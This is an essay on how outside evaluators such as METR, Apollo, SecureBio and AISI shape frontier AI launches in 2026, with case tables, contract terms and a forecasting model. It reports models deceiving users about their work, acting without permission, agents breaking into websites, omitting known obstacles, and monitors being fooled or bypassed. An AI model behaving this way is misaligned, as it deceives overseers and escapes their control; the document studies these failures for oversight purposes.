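OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission more than its predecessor did, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

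There is no public sign that an outside evaluator took part in OpenAI's decision to delay its latest model. AISI had reported a similar fault in the previous model, which may have encouraged OpenAI to look harder for it, but OpenAI had better reasons of its own to look. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that a week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and in some cases accessed government websites without authorisation.

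OpenAI's researchers also had advantages that outside evaluators usually lack. They worked for the company, and they could show that the new model was worse than the one it already sold. An executive can act on that comparison without deciding how dangerous either model is. Cancelling the model was also easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and more capable models on the way.

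Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. On the scale of outcomes, the decision counts as a cancellation because OpenAI moved on to a successor. For customers it was closer to a delay, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement.

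Outsiders had a documented effect on the successor. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its tests asks a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. OpenAI's full set of safeguards blocked every request. SecureBio also tested a variant without the outer filters to see whether the model itself would refuse. That variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

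This weakness mattered because attackers can sometimes get past the filters, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the filters off. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before launch. OpenAI's staff might have noticed the drop from 100% to 2.1% themselves, but the sequence is good evidence that SecureBio's warning prompted the repair or at least sped it up. This is also a rare case where evaluators retested a repair before the model's public release.

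It is less clear that OpenAI had fixed the problems with GPT-6.1. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when describing its work. That is similar to the dishonesty for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a good score less reassuring. AISI found misaligned behaviour in GPT-6.2 too, and OpenAI released the model and included the result in the system card.

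### Launches without timely outside tests

An evaluator can't influence a launch if it gets the model too late or tests a version that the developer then changes. OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before the model's release in February 2025. A week is enough for automated tests, but it would have left METR little time to investigate anything alarming before the launch.

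In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, so readers had no report on its own tests or anyone else's. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). This is a reasonable argument if OpenAI has already tested and released a more capable model. However, OpenAI had advertised that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, and therefore which ones get a public safety report.

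In a similar case that spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for a system card, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. Fortune reported that both Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for late or missing cards. Without a card, outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator objected, though the model may still have been tested.

The EA Crux Project also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing from weeks to days. Some evaluators have since had longer. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, and SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for about three. METR examined a few specific dangers and did not assess GPT-5's alignment or its potential for misuse. Even an evaluator with enough time may therefore not assess the most important risk from a particular model.

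The best-documented recent case is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. AISI had found a problem with the model's safeguards, apparently when its red team got hacking tips out of ChatGPT. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI replied that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to help with hacking). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

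GPT-5.5 counts as a case of added safeguards, although AISI, the government body that found the weakness, could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed it. OpenAI may well have been right about its safeguards, since it had strong reason to fix the weakness and brought in outsiders to check. But OpenAI organised those checks itself, so they were less independent than a retest by AISI would have been.

A year apart, Apollo and AISI each found a serious fault in a version of a model that the developer then changed, and neither had verified the fix when the model was released. In both cases the developer accepted that a fix was needed and decided for itself when it was good enough.

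### When the government intervened

President Trump's June 2026 executive order kept early government access to models voluntary and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what technology American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, reports these events and argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

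The models were Fable and Mythos, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days when it was withdrawn. The withdrawal lasted 19 days. On the scale of outcomes, it is closest to a delay, except that customers lost a model they were already using.

The Commerce Department took two models off the market against the developer's wishes. No advisory evaluator is known to have achieved anything comparable. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy a model but had to leave the decision to the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and its findings may have led to the department's order, though this is speculation. If they did, an evaluator without a veto had influence because its parent body could compel the developer. The Information reported in November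 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. OpenAI could formally refuse, as it could with a recommendation from METR, but it knew that officials might respond to a refusal with an order. Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an adviser whose recommendations no one could enforce.

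The government could force a withdrawal, but that did not ensure that it found the most important problem. Anthropic had restored its models less than four weeks before AISI's July tests. In those tests, Mythos 5, with its hacking filters off, attacked a real open-source project.

### Which decisions become public

The table places the main cases on the scale of outcomes. It omits GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because there is no public record of an outside finding that called for a change before their release.

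| Release | Who found the problem | Who decided | Outcome | Role of outside advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic and Apollo | Anthropic | Safeguards added | Probably small |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Release restricted | None known |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | OpenAI | Safeguards added, but AISI could not verify them | Probably prompted the repair |
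| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Unclear | Commerce Department | Withdrawn for 19 days | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI, at the government's request | Release restricted | The government's request was decisive |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI | Release delayed and restricted, safeguards added | Small at most |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Release cancelled | None known |
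| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio, for the biological safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards added | Probably prompted the repair |

Outside evaluators were mostly involved in cases where safeguards were added, while the developer or the government initiated most of the stronger outcomes. But these eight cases are a poor sample of release decisions, because companies influenced which decisions became public.

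Companies have good reasons to publicise voluntary restraint. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before both its annual conference for software developers and a White House meeting on AI safety that its president was due to attend. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that the confirmation came only after the Wall Street Journal's report, so OpenAI may not have picked the date. But Jain had given the newspaper an interview, and the company came across as careful at a convenient moment. The safety concerns could still have been genuine.

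A company also has to explain a delay when people are already waiting for the product. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a second delay in four weeks to a model that anyone would be able to download. He said the company needed more time for safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI could not recall the model once people had copies, so it had an unusually strong reason to wait.

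Most launch dates are secret until shortly before the launch. If an evaluator reports a serious weakness and the developer quietly delays the launch by ten days, the model will seem to the public to have come out on time. Developers have little reason to reveal such a delay, because customers would learn that the model had a serious fault and rivals would learn that the company was running late. The public record could therefore be missing the kind of influence that evaluators most want to have.

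Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. But he also said that people need a way to find out how companies make these decisions, and that this should not depend solely on a voluntary process. OpenAI has named the two faults but has not said publicly how bad the results were or what score would have been good enough.

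The record could also be missing advice that developers ignored. An evaluator might have asked for a delay and the developer might have launched on schedule, with neither disclosing the request. It is impossible to say whether these cases outnumber quiet delays, so the public record could make evaluators look either weaker or stronger than they are. Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4 is known because Anthropic published it. If another developer left the same advice out of its system card, the public would find out only if the evaluator was free to publish it.

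## How contracts limit what evaluators can see and say

Evaluators usually test an unreleased model because the developer has invited them, and the developer doesn't have to invite them again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the AI agents that four companies use internally, acknowledges that METR relies on strong working relationships with those companies. METR therefore set a fairly high bar for objecting when a company wanted something cut. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.

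A careful evaluator would drop weak claims about any developer, so losing those claims matters less than losing comparisons between developers. The facial analysis audits worked partly because they made companies easy to compare. A report that avoids ranking four developers gives none of them a reason to fear looking worst.

A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is probably true of any single evaluator. Anthropic could manage without METR because it also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, while METR has only a handful of leading developers to study. But an evaluator doesn't always lose access when it criticizes a developer. In May 2026 METR published a review in which it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and three months later METR staff were working inside the company.

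### Access and time

Whether evaluators find a problem depends on their access and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators can do at each level of access to a model. An evaluator with no early access has to test the released product. The product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent the evaluator from running enough tests for a statistically sound result. Anything the evaluator finds comes too late to affect the launch.

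With "black-box" access, the evaluator can send requests to the unreleased model and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. The developer may also supply a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can examine all the model's workings and retrain it. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also helps them avoid false alarms, so executives have less reason to dismiss a warning as a quirk of the test.

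Evaluators can't find some problems by testing the model alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, including whether its monitoring covers everywhere staff use the model. To check this, an evaluator needs company records or employees who can say where the gaps are. Apollo also points out that long before outsiders receive a version to test, a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.

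A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its internal monitoring by playing an AI model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models, which do their hard thinking in writing, would find the monitors very difficult to beat. Someone testing only Anthropic's public products could not have discovered the weakness or the reason it was less alarming than it looked.

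Evaluators also need time to use their access. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix the tests that go wrong and run them again. But the developer has to assign staff to help them and may have to adjust its launch schedule. If a problem takes two weeks to uncover and the evaluators have five days, the executives will approve the launch without hearing about it.

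The Frontier Risk Report avoided this deadline by assessing companies over a fixed month, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, instead of a model just before its release. METR thinks regular assessments of this kind are much more promising for detecting misalignment. But no executive is waiting for the result before making a particular decision, so a bad finding is easier to ignore.

### Confidentiality and redaction

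Evaluators promise to keep most of what they see secret. METR (2026) sorts non-public information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know that METR is testing an unreleased model and which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules still let evaluators report findings to the developer, and they probably encourage developers to share more. But fewer colleagues can check the work, and the public can't ask what came of evaluations it doesn't know about.

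A right of redaction lets the developer remove passages before publication, and its effect depends on which passages are removed. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato, a member of its staff, listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know what kind of material is missing.

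Evaluators can also check how a company redacts its own documents. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full version and assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to redact. The public version left out five passages. A company gains less by redacting an embarrassing passage if an outsider will read it and say whether the redaction was justified.

### Publication vetoes

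A publication veto is a developer's contractual right to stop an evaluator from publishing its report. Anthropic had one over the critical review that METR published in May 2026. METR explained that Anthropic's editorial control was mainly for removing sensitive information, and that the general veto existed because the two organisations were still trying out the process. Anthropic had also agreed that METR could say publicly, at any point, that it was conducting the review, so if Anthropic had blocked publication, people would have noticed that the expected review never appeared.

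Anthropic neither blocked the review nor removed anything from it. This is good evidence of how Anthropic treated one unwelcome review, but not of how often developers use such vetoes, because the public never sees the reports they block. Even an unused veto can affect what evaluators write, because they have a reason to soften a harsh paragraph that could get the whole report blocked.

When a company blocks an evaluator's report, its executives can still learn about the problem the report describes, because company staff have normally read a draft. Blocking the report mainly protects executives from customers, journalists and legislators who might otherwise press them to act.

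METR said in May that it wanted future terms to let companies redact its reviews but not veto them. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's account of misalignment risk for METR under the old terms, because Anthropic had engaged them before the new terms were announced. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it again made no redactions.

### Leaving without a word

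The companies could not veto publication of the Frontier Risk Report, which came out eleven days after the May review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information rather than approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

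The companies could also avoid bad publicity by leaving the project. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave for any reason, and METR would not announce that it had left. The company with the worst private report would have the strongest reason to leave. Its managers would still have the findings, but the public report would cover only the other companies, whose findings were less damaging.

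All four named companies stayed until the end, but under these terms readers would have no way of knowing if a fifth had started and dropped out. Amazon, for example, has worked with METR before but isn't in the report. METR may not have asked it to take part, or Amazon may have declined. There is no sign that it left partway through, but that doesn't rule it out.

Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgment was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note to the reader. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

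### More access, more redaction

Terms improved again in October 2026. Under METR's new approach to risk assessments, it could disclose whether a company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A day after METR published this approach, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the findings. It can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, though it decides what falls into them.

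The first major result was METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

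METR was free to state its main conclusions but not to discuss most of the evidence it had found most informative. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic removed nothing from the May review, which it could have blocked entirely, but in November, when it had no veto, it removed most of the best evidence. The May review was largely about a survey of 16 employees, while the November team had seen far more valuable secrets, so the removals don't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more defensive. As evaluators get deeper access, their conclusions rest on better evidence, but they can publish less of it.

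The missing evidence matters here because much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. METR said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. Outsiders cannot examine the evidence to judge which of them is right about Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Some information that was awkward for developers still became public. METR could question the wording of Anthropic's public estimate in August only because it had also read the less certain private version.

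### The case for secrecy

Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is convenient for a company with rivals, but it also has a safety argument behind it. If AI research is already speeding up dangerously, publishing the methods responsible would speed it up further. Anthropic also says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

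Charnock and colleagues describe how deeper access could cause leaks. An evaluator who studies a model's filters learns how to get past them, and criminals could use that knowledge if it leaked. The probabilities available with grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design. Evaluators who work with several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. METR has worked inside Anthropic and is now starting work at OpenAI, so both companies have reason to consider that risk.

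The paper describes leaks as unlikely and suggests precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which files, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. These precautions make it safer to give evaluators access, but they don't determine what evaluators can publish, which is where the interests of developers and evaluators differ most.

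Companies can also argue that evaluators see more when contracts allow redaction. Without a right to redact, Anthropic would probably not have shown METR its data on training and computing power, and METR would have had to judge from public information. A secret finding can influence a release decision more than a published one if executives believe the first and can dismiss the second as uninformed. This is a good argument for redacting technical details, but a much weaker one for publication vetoes and silent exits, which can hide the conclusion as well as the evidence.

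Letting the company decide what counts as sensitive is still a weakness, even when its reasons are good. METR can tell readers that evidence is missing, but if Anthropic labeled something sensitive when it was merely embarrassing, readers would have to infer that from METR's description of what was left out.

### Embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI

By mid-October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for a government regulator, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

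OpenAI announced its own version on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four outside organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and check whether OpenAI would be able to tell.
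- Transluce, an AI research organisation, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it wants to know how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
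- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

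| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six employees | Six employees |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the November assessment | Four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information in categories defined in advance; Anthropic decides what fits | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
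| Information from employees | About fifteen interviews; rules for publishing what they said not known | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

OpenAI calls its formal confirmation of an employee's statement an "attestation". Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if the system's logs show it or if OpenAI attests to it. Otherwise Apollo has to leave it out, although it can report that OpenAI declined to attest. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company decide whether the public learns the details of a problem that left no written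 record.

The critics complain mainly about access. On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to let evaluators in, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledged to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, which it plausibly does, and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

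OpenAI's own description supports the critics. The company says it offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. In OpenAI's defence, it started the programme voluntarily and describes this as a first phase. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

The narrower access could still be enough to answer the questions that OpenAI and its assessors have agreed on. It is less suited to finding problems that neither side anticipated, because an evaluator who can open only listed records is unlikely to come across an alarming document by accident, as an employee might.

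### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company also depend on its employees being willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the pilot, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". At least one of the dismissals may have involved contact with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face.

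OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It didn't say what information was involved or what the researchers had done with it.

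The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told, without further details, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that "talking to METR" was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

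Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak's job could have included talking to METR and Korbak could still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the messages and the rules. METR had already published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the dispute didn't keep that report from the public. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, which fits its claim that it was not punishing people for cooperating with evaluators.

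The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder whichever account is right. OpenAI's employees know that a colleague who dealt with METR lost their job and blames how those dealings went for it. Unless the company has told employees clearly what they may share, their safest course is to answer only what evaluators ask. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, Apollo's team may hear less from OpenAI's staff than its contract permits, and the attestation rule would not reveal this, because it covers only what employees have said.

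## Forecasting and strengthening an evaluator's influence

An evaluator's advice changes a launch only if it arrives while the developer can still act, gets to someone with the authority to act, and persuades that person. A forecast can give each step a probability and multiply them:

P(change) = P(in time) × P(reaches the decision-maker) × P(accepted)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The third, for example, is the chance that executives accept a recommendation, given that it reached them before they approved the launch.

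The forecast needs a separate estimate for each kind of advice, because different people decide whether to follow it. Whoever writes the system card can correct a sentence in it, and engineers can usually add a filter, but only senior executives can postpone a launch. Evaluators also need more evidence to request a delay, so those requests tend to come later.

### An example with ten recommendations

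Suppose an evaluator has three weeks with an unreleased model and makes ten recommendations, with launch day as the deadline. All percentages in this table are illustrative.

| Advice | Number | In time | Reaches decision-maker | Accepted | Chance of each change | Expected changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a document | 3 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 1.94 |
| Add a safeguard | 3 | 80% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 1.51 |
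| Run more tests | 2 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 28% | 0.56 |
| Delay the release | 1 | 60% | 60% | 15% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Cancel the release | 1 | 60% | 60% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.01 |

The developer would make about 4.1 of the ten changes on average. But nearly all of those would be corrections and safeguards, and the evaluator's advice has only about a 6% chance of stopping or postponing the launch.

The acceptance figures are the easiest to compare with real records, although none of the records fits exactly:

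| Advice | Range for acceptance | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a document | 22–100% | METR expected Anthropic to correct two of the nine problems it raised, including every simple slip in wording |
| Add a safeguard | 43–95% | Recipients completed 43% of the NTSB's 2015–2019 aviation recommendations; vendors patched about 95% of flaws before Project Zero published them |
| Run more tests | 33–100% | Outsiders retested the repair before launch in one of three AI cases; the military agreed to more tests in all three cases GAO described |
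| Delay the release | 0–33% | The Pentagon put all 16 weapons rated unsuitable into production; the FDA waited for a trial in one of three cases |
| Cancel the release | 0–5% | No outside evaluator is known to have got a leading model cancelled; the 5% is a guess |

Some of these records include advice that came too late or never reached the right person, so they underestimate how often decision-makers accept advice that reaches them in time. Also, the Pentagon's test office wasn't formally asking for a delay when it rated a weapon unsuitable.

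No comparable records exist for the other two inputs. A plausible range for arriving in time is 30% to 90%, since some evaluators have had less than a week with a model and others about a month. For reaching the decision-maker, 50% to 95% seems reasonable. Changing one input at a time, for all ten recommendations, gives these totals:

- Acceptance: 1.8 to 5.7 changes
- Arriving in time: 1.5 to 4.5 changes
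- Reaching the decision-maker: 2.3 to 4.4 changes

Acceptance has the widest range, so it affects the result most. However, lateness can lower the result slightly more, and it is easier to prevent because an evaluator can negotiate an earlier start but can't make executives agree. For the delay request, acceptance matters far more than any other factor. Even if the request always arrived in time and reached the chief executive, its chance of success would be only 15%.

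The choice of requests matters about as much as any of the probabilities. If the evaluator replaced its three requests for corrections with three more requests for a delay, the expected total would fall from 4.1 to 2.3, even though the developer would be just as willing to listen.

The forecast also includes changes the developer would have made without the advice. If that is true of half the accepted changes, the evaluator would cause about two changes rather than four.

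The ten outcomes are not independent, because they usually depend on the same report. If the report is late, the developer may ignore all ten recommendations. The average of 4.1 is still right, but a result of zero is much more likely than it would be if each recommendation arrived separately. An evaluator that writes down its forecast before every assessment and compares it with what happened could replace these guesses with its own record after a few launches.

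### Terms to agree before the assessment

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before it starts work. A lawmaker could impose the same terms on every developer.

Evaluators should number their recommendations, and each one should name a recipient, the change wanted and the test that would show it worked. "Repair the filter" and "do not release the model until the repair passes a retest" should have separate numbers. Otherwise a developer could repair the filter, launch on schedule and report that it had followed the advice.

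When an evaluator tests a model before launch, the developer's written reply should be due before executives approve the release. US transport officials have 90 days to answer the National Transportation Safety Board, which is longer than the gap between some AI releases. The reply should say whether the developer accepts each recommendation, when it will finish the work and whether it will release the model before then. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers publish their plans for carrying out the advice, their reasons for declining any of it, and regular updates.

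**A public status list.** The same paper recommends that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including the recommendations developers have not yet dealt with. If a finding is too dangerous to describe, the list can still show, for example, that recommendation 4 concerns a cybersecurity safeguard and remains open. Items the evaluator withdraws should stay on the list with the reason for withdrawal.

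When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, it found a bug that left some AI agents' activity unwatched, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. In another case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it. A later software update could easily reopen a gap like that. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer evaluators to stay inside the company continuously, as federal inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They acknowledge that evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the company, and suggest having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

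If a permanent team isn't possible, some visits could be unannounced, because a developer that knows the date can tidy its records and prepare its staff. But surprise visits are hard to arrange in a company where every visitor needs vetting and a managed laptop, so developers are less likely to volunteer for them.

Charnock and colleagues propose that findings go to a named senior employee responsible for the company's response. Serious or unresolved findings would then go to the board or another oversight body, because the employee may want to play down bad news or may lack the authority to do much about it. In exceptional cases, findings would then go to a government body, though they accept that developers may not agree to this while assessments are voluntary.

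The paper does not specify what should trigger each step. One workable rule would be to report to the board any refused request for a delay and any serious weakness still unfixed when executives are ready to approve the launch. In the example, if a request for a delay had a 90% chance of reaching the decision-maker instead of 60%, its chance of success would rise from about 5% to 8%. The gain is modest, but the rule would also leave a record that the directors knew about the refusal or the weakness.

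A right to publish that an assessment was cut short could strengthen an evaluator's influence. Companies could withdraw from METR's Frontier Risk Report without anyone outside knowing. The embedded assessments paper suggests, as one option, an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but not a statement of the assessment's purpose and dates. The paper favours a stronger rule under which developers can't block publication at all.

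A developer that won't accept the stronger rule might accept the weaker one. When METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. The notice should give the planned and actual end dates and say who ended the assessment. It needn't imply that the company did anything wrong, since evaluators can also run out of staff or money. But a company with a bad result would gain less by leaving the assessment early.

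### Evidence before verdicts

These terms would make an evaluator's advice harder to ignore, which is useful only if the advice is good. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing personally rather than for METR, thinks the discussion of auditing has got ahead of the science and argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it.

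Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists and publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Publication would let developers learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is hard to do privately because they compete. It would also let scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster progress, join the argument about standards, and let readers tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

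The last benefit affects influence most directly. If evaluators publish only a conclusion such as "the risk is low", a developer can hire whichever one is most likely to give that conclusion. Requiring evaluators to show their evidence makes a weak investigation easier to spot.

The best evidence is often secret, as it was in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible, and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. A realistic minimum is for evaluators to publish the evidence they can, say what kind they left out, and explain how much their conclusion depends on it. Policymakers should give less weight to conclusions that rest mainly on unpublished evidence.

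### What the law requires

Laws on outside evaluation mostly require developers to disclose information. None of the main ones requires a developer to answer an evaluator's recommendations.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it requires or would require | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Law | Publish safety practices and report serious incidents | Disclose |
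| Illinois's SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Have an outside audit every year and publish a redacted report | Undergo an audit and disclose the result |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Have qualified outside evaluators test models | Undergo evaluation |
| US Senate draft on catastrophic risk | Talks stalled in September 2026 | Design models to prevent catastrophes and show proof on request | Answer the government, not the evaluator |
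| UK testing | Voluntary | Nothing yet | None |

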